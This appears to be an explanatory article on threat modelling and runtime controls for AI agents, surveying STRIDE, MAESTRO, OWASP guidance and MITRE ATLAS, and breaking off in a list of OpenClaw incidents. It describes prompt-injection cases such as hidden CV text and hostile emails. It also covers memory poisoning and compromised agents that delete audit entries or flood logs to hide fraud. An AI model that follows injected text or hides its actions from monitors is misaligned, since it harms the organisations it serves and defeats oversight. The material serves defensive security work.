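# Threat models and reference frameworks for AI agents, and how they relate to runtime controls

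## AI agents, threat models and runtime controls: the basic ideas

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses the next steps and acts through tools, often keeping memory between steps. Developers build agents to write software, handle customer requests and process office paperwork. Because an agent can take actions as well as answer questions, a successful attack on it can leak a document or send a payment to the wrong account.

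People who secure AI agents use threat models and runtime controls. A threat model is a written analysis of one system that covers what the system is, what can go wrong, what the team will do about it, and whether that was enough. Teams seldom write one from scratch. They draw on reference frameworks, which are published methods, lists of risks, catalogues of attacks or catalogues of controls that many teams can apply to their own systems. A runtime control is a mechanism that acts while the agent runs, by enforcing rules, detecting attacks, containing damage or recording events. A threat model is a document, so somebody has to turn its findings into runtime controls before they can block or detect anything.

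### How an agent runs

The core of an agent is a loop. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, sets it out for Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, which runs on the user's own machine. Other agents differ in detail but follow much the same course:

1. Input. The agent program takes the user's request and assembles a prompt around it: standing instructions, definitions of the available tools, some facts about the working environment, then the request.
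2. Model call. The program sends the prompt to the model, which returns text.
3. Tool call. That text is either an answer for the user or a request to run a function outside the model, such as listing the files in a folder. The model runs nothing itself. The program around it carries out the request.
4. Tool result. The program appends the tool's output to the prompt.
5. Memory. The lengthening prompt serves as the agent's short-term memory, and some agents also write to a store that outlasts the session.
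6. Next step. The program calls the model again with the longer prompt, and the cycle repeats until the model returns a message for the user instead of a tool call.

A single request can set off hundreds of tool calls. In Codex, each new prompt contains the whole previous prompt, unchanged, with new material added at the end, so a sentence that enters at the third step is still in the prompt at the thirtieth. When the prompt nears the size of the context window, the most text the model can handle in one call, Codex "compacts" the conversation by replacing the history with a shorter set of items that represents it. Long-term memory lasts even longer. OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), a threat guide from a foundation that publishes free software security advice, treats both short-term and long-term memory as targets, because an attacker who plants a false entry in a persistent store can influence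 future sessions.

The important gap for security is in step 3, after the model makes a request and before the program executes it. Ordinary code placed there can inspect the request and refuse it. A fixed place where such a check can run is called an interception point. The loop has several others, such as just before a tool result enters the prompt.

### Prompt injection: instructions and data in one stream

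The model receives everything in the loop as one sequence of text. Codex labels the items with roles (system, developer, user and assistant, in descending order of priority), which indicate how much weight the model should give each item. But a web page or email that a tool fetches enters the same sequence as the developer's instructions, and if it contains a sentence phrased as an order, the model may carry it out. Text from an untrusted source that the model treats as instructions is called prompt injection.

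Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) links the weakness to a long line of older attacks that mix data with commands. In a buffer overflow, an attacker sends a string of data so long that part of it turns into commands. In SQL injection, the attacker hides database commands in an ordinary entry, such as a name typed into a web form.

Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection by keeping commands separate from data, so the database cannot read an attacker's input as a command. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that language models have no equivalent. He wrote the piece in December 2025 for security staff who, in his experience, assume the two problems are alike. A model only predicts the next token (a word or a fragment of one) from all the text so far,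 and nothing in that process marks some of the text as data. In his example, a recruiter's system asks a model to score CVs. A candidate adds hidden text telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the CV, and the model follows that text as if it were the recruiter's command.

Developers can train a model to give priority to its proper instructions, mark outside text as data, or scan incoming text for signs of an attack. David C regards all of these as attempts to add a distinction between instructions and data to a technology that lacks one. They make a successful attack less likely, but he warns buyers against any product whose maker claims to "stop" prompt injection. He concludes that the problem may never go away, which is a judgement about how current models work rather than a proof, but the results so far support it. *Agentic AI Security*, a survey by Chhabra, Datta and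 colleagues (2025), reports that attackers who adapted their wording to get past eight defences built for this purpose succeeded 50% of the time.

The same survey distinguishes direct injection, in which the user is the attacker, from indirect injection, in which the attacker controls something the agent reads. Indirect injection is more serious for agents because the attacker needs no access to the agent. In the EchoLeak case of mid-2025, emails containing engineered prompts could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant send out sensitive data without any action by the user.

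### The confused deputy: why harm depends on permissions

An injected instruction can make a chatbot without tools say something foolish or false. If an agent can read a company's files and send email, the same instruction can make it send those files to a stranger. The attacker only has to supply text, because the agent already has permission to read the files and send email.

Security engineers knew this pattern decades before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, a program that translates code, had permission to write in its own home directory because it kept usage statistics there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The user wasn't allowed to write to that file,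 but the operating system checked the compiler's permission and let it overwrite the billing records.

Hardy attributes the fault to the compiler having two sources of authority, the user who ran it and its own licence to write in the directory, and no way to keep them apart. His remedy was the capability, a token that identifies a file and grants the right to write to it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the debugging file, and the compiler would use only that one. A user without a capability for the billing file could not name it as a target.

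Agents have a worse version of this problem. David C calls the language model an "inherently confusable deputy". A programmer can rewrite a compiler to use the right authority for each job, but nobody can guarantee which authority a model will use once its prompt contains hostile text. Capabilities still help because they limit which rights an agent can misuse, but the agent can always choose wrongly among the rights it holds. David C therefore measures the possible harm by the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools.

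He also cites a rule from a discussion between the software developer Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. An agent that reads email from strangers would then have no privileged tools. Applied strictly, the rule forbids much of what companies want from agents, since they often want them to handle outsiders' requests using inside information.

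Checking each permission separately is also not enough. OWASP points out that an agent can chain tools in ways no one planned, for example by fetching sensitive data with one tool and then putting it in a reply that an outsider will read. The agent may be authorized to make every call in such a chain.

### Threat modelling: four questions, assets and trust boundaries

Threat modelling means working out such possibilities for a particular system, preferably before an attacker does. The Threat Modeling Manifesto, which fifteen practitioners wrote in 2020, organises it around four questions in its section *What is threat modeling?* Tufts University traces these questions to an earlier book by Adam Shostack, one of the fifteen. For an agent, the questions are as follows.

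1. "What are we working on?" The team describes the agent as it really operates: who talks to it, what it reads, which tools it can call, what it remembers.
2. "What can go wrong?" The team lists threats, such as a supplier's document that carries hidden instructions.
3. "What are we going to do about it?" For each threat the team changes the design, adds a control, or accepts the risk.
4. "Did we do a good enough job?" The team checks the result, and returns to the first question when the agent changes.

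Shostack (2024), in *Understanding the Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, words the last question without "enough", but the word is useful for agents because some risk always remains. Residual risk is the risk that is left after the chosen controls are in place and that someone has accepted. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* treats it as an expected property of systems whose output varies from run to run, rather than an engineering failure.

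Answering the first two questions requires two more ideas. Assets are the things worth protecting. Microsoft advises teams to start with assets rather than attacks, and its list extends beyond databases and passwords to the integrity of the agent's instructions and actions, and users' trust in it. It also advises teams to decide early which actions the system must never take.

A trust boundary is a point where data or requests pass between parts of a system that the team trusts to different degrees. In *Threat Modeling*, a Microsoft article that long predates AI agents, Hernan, Lambert and colleagues draw it as a dotted line on a data flow diagram, which shows a system's processes, data stores, data flows and outside parties. They call it perhaps the most subjective part of the diagram. In ordinary software, the boundary usually falls at the network connection. An agent also has one where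 the prompt is assembled, because text from strangers is combined there with the developer's text, so Microsoft's guidance treats prompt assembly as a security boundary in its own right. There are further boundaries where a tool call leaves the agent for another system and where text enters long-term memory.

### The six STRIDE categories

To answer the second question, many teams use STRIDE, a set of six threat categories that Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg devised in 1999 and Microsoft popularized. Each category covers the loss of one security property. In the table below, the properties come from Hernan and colleagues, and the plain meanings follow Microsoft's *Threat modeling framework*. The information disclosure example draws on *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026), a source code audit of agent software. The other examples draw on *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), a paper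 about identity and accountability for agents.

| Category | Plain meaning | Property lost | Example with an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Pretending to be someone or something else | Authentication | An attacker presents the credentials of a registered agent that belongs to somebody else |
| Tampering | Changing data without authorization | Integrity | An altered model replaces the approved one while the agent is in service |
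| Repudiation | Disowning an action | Non-repudiation | The agent's owner denies responsibility for what it did |
| Information disclosure | Seeing data without permission | Confidentiality | Private data leaves the agent's machine inside a web address or a log message |
| Denial of service | Overwhelming the system | Availability | An attacker creates a mass of agents that use up storage and bandwidth |
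| Elevation of privilege | Having permissions one should not have | Authorization | The agent spends more than the budget its owner assigned |

The team goes through its diagram element by element. Hernan and colleagues apply all six categories to processes. They apply tampering, information disclosure and denial of service to data flows and data stores, and spoofing and repudiation to people and systems outside the system being modelled.

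STRIDE has no separate category for prompt injection. One team might file it under tampering, because the attacker alters what goes into the prompt, and another under elevation of privilege, because the attacker gains the use of the agent's tools. Recent adaptations of STRIDE to AI also differ in what they mean by elevation of privilege. In *STRIDE-AI* (2026), it means getting past a model's safety guardrails. In *Who is the 'I' in AI?* it means an agent exceeding the authority its owner delegated, and in the source-code audit it means a file path or sandbox setting that opens up resources on the host computer. All three are real dangers, and a team that looked for only one would miss the others. The categories help teams think of threats but don't cover every threat, and Hernan and colleagues tell readers not to worry about the labels.

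More seriously, they also admit that a team that has dealt with every threat to every component can argue that the system is secure but cannot prove it, because threats often appear only when sound components are combined. An agent creates a new combination each time the model picks its next tool.

### Four kinds of reference framework

STRIDE is a method, which is one of four kinds of things people call a "framework". The four kinds differ in the information a team supplies and the result it gets.

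| Kind | What the team brings | What it takes away | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | A description of its own system | Threats to that system, part by part | STRIDE |
| List of risks | The type of system it is building | Common dangers to check for | OWASP's Top 10 for language-model applications |
| Catalogue of attacks | A component or a threat of concern | Techniques that attackers use against it | MITRE ATLAS |
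| Catalogue of controls | A threat it has already identified | Defences to consider | AIDEFEND |

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a taxonomy of the ways adversaries attack AI systems. Security researchers assembled AIDEFEND, a collection of countermeasures, as its counterpart. An opinion article in Infosecurity Magazine matches such frameworks to the manifesto's questions. It pairs the first question with MAESTRO, a method that divides an agent system into layers, the second with ATLAS and the OWASP lists, and the third with AIDEFEND. It pairs the fourth with the AI Risk Management Framework from the US standards institute NIST, a scheme for governing AI risk in general, including fairness and privacy.

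Actual documents can combine several of these kinds. OWASP's *Agentic AI* lists 17 threats, from memory poisoning to supply chain compromise, but it also gives mitigations for each one and works through example systems, so it serves as a list of risks, a small catalogue of controls and a demonstration of method. All four kinds are written for people to read and act on, and none receives a live tool call or returns a decision on it.

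### Four kinds of runtime control

Enforcement means deciding whether an action may proceed before it takes effect, and stopping it if not. The decision is based on the proposed action, its context and a set of rules. Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification*, introduced in June 2026, is a recent example. It defines eight interception points in the agent's loop, at each of which the program hosting the agent submits a snapshot of the situation and a policy file, and receives a verdict. The verdict may be to allow, warn, deny or escalate, and the host must then carry it out. The rules are applied by a policy engine, which is software outside the model, so hostile text in the prompt cannot manipulate it as it might manipulate the model.

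Monitoring means observing an agent's actions and raising an alert or starting a response, without necessarily stopping the action first. When Microsoft (2026) announced the general release of Agent 365, its product for managing agents, it described security teams examining an agent's file access and network behaviour and writing their own detection rules. It presented policy-based limits on what agents may do as a separate capability that goes beyond monitoring.

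Containment limits the damage an agent can do, whatever the model decides. It sets fixed bounds on files, networks, credentials or spending, which make some actions impossible. For example, Codex runs its shell tool, which executes commands on the user's machine, in a sandbox with restricted access. Bolin notes that the sandbox covers only that tool. Tools that the user connects from other suppliers have to enforce their own guardrails, so an agent described as sandboxed may still have tools that run outside the sandbox.

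Recording turns events into evidence. David C recommends logging enough to identify suspicious activity, which could include the model's full input and output and every tool use. He adds that failed tool calls deserve attention, because attackers usually need several attempts and the early ones leave traces. Logging doesn't block any action, but monitoring depends on it, as does any later attempt to establish who or what caused a loss.

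One product may combine several of these functions. OWASP's guide instead groups its advice into proactive, reactive and detective steps, and a single mechanism can appear under more than one of them.

### An example: the accounts-payable agent

A company might use an agent to handle suppliers' invoices. The agent reads emails that suppliers send to a shared mailbox, looks up the matching purchase orders, drafts payments, and replies to the suppliers. OWASP's guide models a similar agent that processes employees' expense claims.

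The agent has these parts:

- a language model, which reads each case and chooses the next step;
- an agent program, which runs the loop, holds the company's standing instructions and carries out tool calls;
- a mailbox tool, which fetches suppliers' emails and their attachments;
- a purchase-order tool, which queries the company's order database;
- a payment tool, which creates a draft in the finance system, where releasing the money is a separate step outside the agent;
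- a reply tool, which sends email to suppliers;
- a memory, which keeps the history of the current case and notes on each supplier from earlier ones;
- the accounts and credentials under which the tools reach the mailbox, the database and the finance system.

Practitioners disagree about where to start securing such an agent. Some start with the system's design, because they think the worst weaknesses lie in how the parts connect and in what the agent has the power to do. Others prefer to start with recorded attacks and shared lists, because they think past attacks are a better guide than what a design team imagines. Advocates of enforcement would check every action before the agent takes it, since nobody can rely on the model to refuse an injected instruction. Advocates of monitoring reply that no set of rules can cover every harmful sequence of permitted actions, so defenders have to watch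 what the agent does and respond when its behaviour changes.

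## The case for starting from the system's design

Two agents built on the same language model can pose very different risks, because an injected instruction can make an agent do only what its permissions allow. People who start from design therefore want teams to analyse how their agent's parts connect and what those parts can reach before choosing controls. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, and OWASP's Agentic Security Initiative, which produced OWASP's threat guide, have each published detailed instructions for this analysis.

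### Building limits into the architecture

*Designing Agentic AI Systems with the ORCHIDEAS Framework* (Huang, 2026) argues that adding runtime checks to an otherwise trusting system makes its security depend on perfect checks, and no checks are perfect. Ken Huang, who runs an AI consultancy and co-chairs the alliance's AI safety working groups, wants developers to arrange the system's parts so that a forbidden action has no way to take effect.

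In one of his examples, an agent holds a token that lets it read a single customer's record, for one task, for 60 seconds. The token is a capability in Hardy's sense. The agent cannot use it to read another customer's record, or the same record an hour later, even if it follows an injected instruction to do so. If the agent instead had access to the whole customer database, one bad query that got past a filter could expose everything in it.

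Huang recommends that a team first decide how much autonomy the agent gets for each thing it can do. The most important consideration is whether someone can undo the action. Others include how many people it affects, what it costs and whether regulators care about it. His scale runs from level 0, where the agent recommends and a person acts, to level 5, full autonomy, which he thinks isn't ready for consequential work. For consequential actions, he would keep most agents at level 1 (narrow tasks whose results people review) or level 2 (independent work within a defined scope). He warns that a team that makes these decisions late may have to rewrite the software that coordinates the agent.

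Structural defenses and runtime checks overlap. Something has to inspect each token while the agent runs, and in Huang's design every action passes through a decision point that reads a written policy, which is itself a runtime control. The design adds a guarantee that no action can bypass that point, but the guarantee can fail. Huang describes an agent that may not send external email but can call another tool, which triggers an automated message to the outside. A team has to find such routes before it can close them. His tokens also record the agent's "intent", which a classification model extracts from the user's request, so part of the structure still depends on a model's output.

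### MAESTRO's seven layers

In *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, Huang (2025) reviewed six older methods for finding threats, including STRIDE. He concluded that none dealt adequately with agents' unpredictable choices, attacks on machine learning such as corrupted training data, or agents that influence one another. He proposed a replacement, MAESTRO (Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk, and Outcome), which divides an agent system into seven layers. A team using it looks for threats in each layer and then for threats that span several layers.

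The table gives one threat per layer from Huang's longer lists. The middle column shows which parts of the accounts-payable agent belong to each layer, following the component lists in the MAESTRO playbook, a later and fuller guide to the method.

| Layer | In the accounts-payable agent | One threat |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Foundation models | The language model | A hidden trigger in the model sets off malicious behaviour |
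| 2. Data operations | The stored notes on suppliers | An attacker plants false content in the data the agent retrieves |
| 3. Agent frameworks | The agent program and its tool definitions | A software library the program depends on contains malicious code |
| 4. Deployment and infrastructure | The servers that run the agent | An attacker alters the packaged software that the servers load |
| 5. Evaluation and observability | Logs, alerts and the screens where staff review decisions | False monitoring data hides an incident from the security team |
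| 6. Security and compliance | Accounts, credentials and any policy engine | An attacker corrupts the data of an AI security tool, so it misjudges threats |
| 7. Agent ecosystem | Suppliers, staff and outside services | A malicious agent poses as a legitimate one |

Layer 6 cuts across all the others, because every layer needs access controls.

Huang treats the monitoring tools in layer 5 as targets, like the rest of the system. An attacker could plant code in a monitoring tool to copy data or hide malicious behaviour. Logs and dashboards can also leak the sensitive material they collect. MAESTRO's *Cross-Layer Threat Scenarios* describes a compromised agent that deletes selected audit entries while keeping its actions within normal thresholds. MAESTRO's *Threat Taxonomy* describes an attacker who floods the logs with legitimate-looking entries until nobody investigates the ones that matter.

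The system's design largely determines whether an attacker can delete evidence, because it sets who can write to the logs. If the accounts-payable agent used one account to draft payments and manage its own log, an injected instruction could create a false draft and erase the record of it. OWASP's model of an expense-claim agent describes a similar case, where prompt injection makes a logging agent remove fraudulent transactions. A separate account that can add entries but not delete them would prevent the deletion, though not the flooding. A company that plans to rely on monitoring has to settle such questions before it can trust its logs.

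### From the layers to a written threat model

Huang's original post gave six steps, from breaking the system into layers to implementing and monitoring the mitigations. The MAESTRO playbook expands them to ten phases:

1. Business context. The team records what the agent is for, which regulations apply and how much risk the company will accept.
2. Architecture. It lists every component, assigns each to a layer and traces the data flows.
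3. Threat actors. It considers who might attack, including other agents that an attacker has already taken over.
4. Trust boundaries. It finds each crossing point and examines the checks there.
5. Asset flows. It follows sensitive data, credentials and the agent's memory from creation to deletion.
6. Threat identification. It works through each layer, then looks for attacks that cross layers.
7. Mitigation planning. It chooses controls for each threat.
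8. Code validation. It looks in the source code for evidence that each control exists.
9. Residual risk. It assesses what remains and who accepts it.
10. Output. It produces the threat model, a schedule of repairs and a list of events that should prompt an update.

In phase 7, every threat that the team rates high or critical needs at least one control that prevents it and one that detects it, so an analysis that starts from design soon arrives at runtime controls. The playbook ranks the candidates by a formula:

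priority = (severity × likelihood × implementation gap) ÷ implementation cost

The team rates severity, likelihood and cost in words such as "low" and "high". The ranking depends on the numbers the team assigns to those words, so a different scale can reorder the list.

Phase 8 guards against controls that are documented but not implemented. If the team cannot see the source code, as when it buys an agent from a vendor, it must count each mitigation as planned rather than implemented unless the vendor's attestations or an outside audit provide evidence. Every risk that the company accepts or defers in phase 9 needs a named owner, who reviews critical risks monthly and low risks once a year.

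The method takes effort, and MAESTRO's *Overview* calls it "likely overkill" for a single model call with no tools, memory or autonomy. To reduce the work, the playbook also comes as an interactive agent that runs in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The agent drafts the threats and mitigations, and the user confirms each phase. The MAESTRO project warns users to get it only from the official repository, since other copies may contain altered instructions or weakened mitigations.

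### Attacks that cross layers

A team that examines one layer at a time can miss an attack that moves between them. In Huang's original example, an attacker breaks into the infrastructure at layer 4 and plants false data in the agent's store at layer 2. The next update of the model uses that data, which corrupts layer 1. The playbook describes seven such patterns and works one through in detail, for an agent that approves employees' expense claims:

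1. The model invents a company rule that expenses under $1,000 need no receipt. The real policy requires receipts above $25.
2. The agent's working notes feed into its searchable store of policies, so the invented rule enters the store. Nothing there distinguishes the model's own text from a genuine document.
3. An employee claims $950 without a receipt. The agent looks up the policy, retrieves the invented rule and approves the claim.
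4. The payment goes out before anyone sees the decision.

A reviewer who looked only at the model would note that it sometimes produces false information. A reviewer who looked only at the store would protect it from outsiders but overlook the model as a source of false data. A reviewer who looked only at the tools would find a valid call with valid parameters. Only a reviewer who followed the rule from the model into the store and then to the payment would see the loss.

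The scenario is hypothetical, so it shows that such a chain is possible but not how often one occurs. It also shows why designers should finish the analysis before choosing a control. A policy engine that checked only whether the agent may approve claims under $1,000 would let this payment through. Keeping the model's own text out of the policy store would remove the cause, as would recording where each entry came from and having the agent treat only genuine documents as policy.

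### OWASP's six questions and fifteen threats

OWASP's *Agentic AI* guide also begins with the agent's parts but requires less work from the reader. Its reference architecture is a generic diagram on which a team can locate its own components. The diagram shows an application with the agent built in, one or more models, the tools and services they call, and stores for long-term memory and reference documents. For systems with several agents, it adds channels between them and sometimes a coordinating agent. OWASP identifies memory and tools as the two main routes of attack.

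The team then answers six questions to identify the threats that apply. The table groups OWASP's original fifteen threats, T1 to T15, under those questions, with an example from the guide for each.

| Question about the agent | Threats if the answer is yes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Does it decide its own steps? | T6 goal manipulation; T7 misaligned or deceptive behaviour; T8 untraceable actions | An attacker adds small sub-goals until the agent drifts from its task |
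| Does it rely on stored memory? | T1 memory poisoning; T5 cascading hallucinations | An attacker repeats a false price rule until a travel agent records chartered flights as free |
| Does it act through tools? | T2 tool misuse; T3 privilege compromise; T4 resource overload; T11 unexpected code execution | A booking agent reserves 500 seats instead of one |
| Does it rely on authentication? | T9 identity spoofing | A thief uses a long-lived access token to act as the agent |
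| Does it need people to do its work? | T10 overwhelmed human reviewers; T15 manipulation of users | An assistant shows the attacker's bank details as a supplier's, and the user pays |
| Does it work with other agents? | T12 poisoned communication; T13 rogue agents; T14 human attacks on multi-agent systems | A rogue agent poses as the one that approves payments |

In December 2025, OWASP (2025) released version 1.1 of the guide, a "minor update" that accompanied its Top 10 list of risks for agents. This version contains the fifteen older threats as well as T16, abuse of the protocols that connect agents and tools, and T17, supply chain compromise. The MAESTRO playbook uses only the older fifteen and numbers its own threats from T16 to T47, so a team that cites T17 has to specify which document it is using.

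For the accounts-payable agent, the answer is yes to every question except the last, so only T12, T13 and T14 are ruled out. The questions narrow the list very little for an agent with memory, tools and human approval. They are more useful for tying each threat to the feature that creates it. For example, if the company decides the agent doesn't need notes on suppliers from earlier cases, it removes the place where a false entry could persist between cases.

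OWASP chose not to follow any single method. It considers STRIDE and PASTA (another older method) too rooted in traditional software flaws to use on agents without extension. It calls MAESTRO a comprehensive extension but did not build the guide on it, because a formal method can put off newcomers who are still trying to understand the threats, and because MAESTRO also covers general machine-learning and application threats that OWASP handles in other guides. OWASP advises each organisation to pick a method that suits it, and highlights what MAESTRO adds for agents. This endorsement is not fully independent, because Huang is a core contributor to the OWASP guide.

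### Which mitigations need something running

The guide's six mitigation playbooks correspond to the six questions. They label steps as proactive, reactive or detective, but these labels do not separate decisions a team can settle at design time from mechanisms that must run alongside the agent. For example, OWASP lists monitoring the agent's behaviour as proactive and requiring users to approve financial tool calls as reactive, although the approval has to come before the call. The table re-sorts some of the steps by whether they need a runtime tool.

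| Playbook | Design or build choices | Steps that presuppose a runtime tool |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Manipulated reasoning | Give the agent fewer tools | Block unexpected changes of goal; keep logs that nobody can alter |
| 2. Memory | Separate users' sessions; keep data for a shorter time | Scan entries before storing them; restore an earlier state after an anomaly |
| 3. Tools and supply chain | Review and sign prompt templates and tool definitions | Run tools in a sandbox; limit call rates; obtain approval for financial actions; detect harmful chains of calls |
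| 4. Identity and privileges | Define narrow roles; forbid delegation outside set workflows | Re-authenticate long sessions; withdraw elevated rights when they expire |
| 5. Human reviewers | Decide which tasks need a person and which do not | Rank the review queue by risk; flag refusals that someone later reverses |
| 6. Several agents | Limit which agents may communicate | Authenticate messages; isolate an agent that misbehaves |

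The boundary is not exact, since a narrow role, for instance, has no effect unless some system checks it. But most of OWASP's steps belong in the right-hand column. A team that has completed the analysis still has to build or buy most of the mitigations.

The left-hand column is shorter, but its entries work without having to recognise an attack. An agent with no tool for running commands cannot run one, however an attacker words the request. By contrast, a mechanism that blocks changes to an agent's goal must first detect them. OWASP also recommends "probabilistic truth-checking" of new memories, but does not explain how to build it or how often it succeeds.

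### Whether STRIDE still works for agents

Huang accepts STRIDE as a starting point but objects that its six categories leave out data poisoning and other attacks on machine learning, and that it handles autonomous behaviour and interactions between agents poorly. Bishop Fox's *Taking Maestro in Stride*, by Shad Malloy, a consultant at the security firm, instead attributes the difficulty to STRIDE's diagram. The diagram gives each element one role, but an agent can be a process, a data store and an outside party at once. It may also be a trusted insider to one process and a potentially hostile outsider to another.

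Malloy nevertheless keeps STRIDE, and explains when to use it through three versions of a flight-booking agent. The first only looks up approved vendors and employees' travel profiles in an internal database. He argues that STRIDE is enough here because the threats would hardly change if an ordinary program replaced the agent. The second version can call airlines' systems and the company's approval process. For this one, Malloy uses MAESTRO and finds threats such as an airline's reply that contains an instruction to ignore the approval steps. In the third version, the company deploys the agent widely, among honest staff, malicious people and other firms' AI systems, and Malloy combines the two methods. He adds that some organisations begin by assuming that their own agents are insider threats.

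His test of imagining an ordinary program in the agent's place is useful, but a team should apply it to the data the agent reads as well as to the system diagram. If outsiders can write any of the text in that internal database, even a lookup agent is open to prompt injection, unlike an ordinary program.

Threats are also no easier to sort into MAESTRO's layers than into STRIDE's categories. Huang lists tool misuse under layer 7, the playbook puts it in layer 3, and Bishop Fox puts it in layer 4. Bishop Fox also assigns excessive permissions to layer 6 in one example and layer 4 in another. Like STRIDE's categories, the layers are more useful for finding threats than for classifying them. A careful team using STRIDE could also have found the expense-claim problem, because its data flow diagram would include an arrow from the model to the policy store, and STRIDE includes checking stores for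 tampering.

Neither Huang's introduction of MAESTRO nor Bishop Fox's comparison reports a trial in which separate teams used MAESTRO and STRIDE to model the same agent. The case for MAESTRO rests on argument and worked examples, which support using it to widen a STRIDE analysis but do not show that it should replace one. Malloy cares little which method is used and judges a threat model by whether it improves the system.

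### When the agent changes and the diagram does not

Leath and Huang (2026), in *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models*, concede that an agent's trust boundaries do not stay where the team drew them in a diagram. After a single message from a user, the model may read a file, run a command, query a database and send the results to an outside address. Each action crosses a different boundary, and the model selects the actions at runtime. Developers also change the agent by adding a tool, editing the standing instructions or connecting a new memory, and the threat model soon becomes out of date.

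The usual reply is to treat the threat model like code. The MAESTRO playbook recommends keeping it in version control alongside the software and reviewing it after incidents, at major releases and, for high-risk agents, every quarter. Leath and Huang recheck it automatically whenever a developer proposes a change. Their open-source tool, TITO, reads the agent's source code, lists its assets and data flows, and classifies the threats by both MAESTRO and an extended form of STRIDE.

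In a test on a representative assistant with five tools, including one for running commands and one for querying a database, TITO found 24 assets, 169 data flows and nine threats in about three seconds. One threat was a path from the user's text through the model to the command tool with no permission check. The assistant also saved its conversations to long-term memory, so an injection could outlast the session.

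When TITO runs in a build pipeline, which automatically tests each proposed change, it compares the threats before and after the change. The developer sees only the new or altered threats, and the pipeline rejects the change if any of them exceeds a set severity. Leath and Huang report that every agent with tool access has critical findings. Without this comparison, a rule that rejected any code with a critical threat would block every change to such an agent, including fixes.

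Leath and Huang describe their own tool and give no figures for the threats it misses or the false alarms it raises. They claim a "measurable behavioral shift" among developers who use it, but report no measurements. They also acknowledge that reading source code covers only layers 1 to 3. The other four need information from the running system.

Rechecking at each change accounts for what the developers alter, but it does not predict which boundaries the model will cross in a particular run. A team can deal with that by assuming the worst and treating every tool the agent holds as reachable from any text it reads. For the accounts-payable agent, the team would draw a path from every supplier's email to the payment tool, even if the standing instructions forbid that path. Such a diagram stays accurate until somebody changes the agent, but it contains many paths that the agent may never take.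 TITO produced 204 recommended mitigations for one moderately complex agent, and no team is likely to carry out all of them before release. The pipeline can reject a developer's change, but it cannot stop the released agent from following any path that the team left open.

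## The case for starting from recorded attacks and shared lists

Leath and Huang's tool recommended 204 mitigations for one moderately complex agent, and a team that receives such a list has to decide what to build first. A system diagram shows the paths an attacker could take, but not which ones attackers use. Some practitioners therefore start with a record of attacks that have worked against similar systems. They also want defenders to use the same names for the same attacks, so that companies can learn from each other's incident reports even when they run different agents.

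MITRE and OWASP maintain the best-known collections of this kind. MITRE's ATLAS breaks attacks into steps, and OWASP's Top 10 lists cover the risks its contributors consider most serious. Thoughtworks (2026), a software consultancy, reports that teams without a shared vocabulary often overlook security risks or reduce them to a "checkbox exercise".

### How ATLAS is built

ATLAS complements ATT&CK, MITRE's broader catalogue of attacks on computer systems, and uses the same basic structure. It has four main kinds of entry:

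- A tactic is the attacker's goal at one stage of an attack, such as obtaining credentials.
- A technique is a way of reaching that goal, such as reading the credentials in an agent's configuration file. Some techniques have sub-techniques for particular variants.
- A mitigation is a defence against one or more techniques.
- A case study follows one attack from start to finish and matches its steps to techniques.

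Since the autumn of 2025, techniques have also carried a maturity label. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines three levels. A technique is "feasible" if it has worked in a research or academic setting, "demonstrated" if it has worked in a red team exercise (an attack carried out with permission) or in a demonstration on a realistic system, and "realized" if a threat actor has used it in a real incident. The labels describe the evidence for a technique rather than the damage it could do, so a demonstrated technique may do as much harm as a realized one. They also allow ATLAS to include a technique before any criminal has used it.

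ATLAS links techniques to mitigations only loosely. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) writes this link as a relation R ⊆ T × M, where T is the set of techniques and M the set of mitigations. If the pair (t, m) belongs to R, ATLAS offers m as a defence against t, but the pair doesn't include a figure for how often m works. The paper also notes that the mitigations are abstractions, independent of any technology, so somebody has to specify what counts as evidence that one is in place.

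One ATLAS mitigation, for example, is to restrict an agent's use of tools on untrusted data. Every supplier's email is untrusted data to the accounts-payable agent, so applying this literally would stop it from drafting any payment. The team can use the mitigation as a starting point, but would have to write a narrower rule, such as letting the agent draft a payment only when the amount matches a purchase order and the bank details match those already in the finance system.

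### Agent techniques since late 2025

MITRE added its first group of techniques aimed at agents in autumn 2025, working with Zenity, which sells security for AI agents. Zenity counts 14 techniques and sub-techniques in the group, including poisoning an agent's memory, changing its configuration, and sending data out through one of its own tools. Later additions include "AI agent clickbait", which Akamai's *What Is MITRE ATLAS and How Do Security Teams Use It?* describes as web pages, documents or screen elements that an attacker designs to steer an agent's decisions.

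The catalogue has grown quickly. Version 5.0.0, the first with agent techniques, had 15 tactics, 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques, 26 mitigations and 33 case studies. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*, a security vendor's guide, lists 16 tactics, 84 techniques, 56 sub-techniques, 32 mitigations and 42 case studies for version 5.1.0, released in November 2025. Version 5.4.0 added more in February 2026.

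Cunningham and Dotter (2026) report in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that MITRE has since moved to monthly releases. Their project with sixteen companies, which completed a phase of work with the April 2026 updates, helped develop more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques, 10 mitigations and 20 case studies. At that rate, any count of ATLAS entries soon goes out of date, so a threat model that cites ATLAS should give the version used.

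### What MITRE learned from OpenClaw

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that carries out tasks across a user's systems without continuous supervision. Users extend it with "skills", which are packages that other people write and share. In February 2026, MITRE (2026) published a rapid investigation of four incidents, all of them findings by security researchers:

1. Exposed control panels (25 January). A researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control interfaces open to the public internet. He or she could read the credentials for connected applications in the configuration file, and by typing requests into the chat could gain full administrative rights inside the agent's container, the isolated environment in which it ran.
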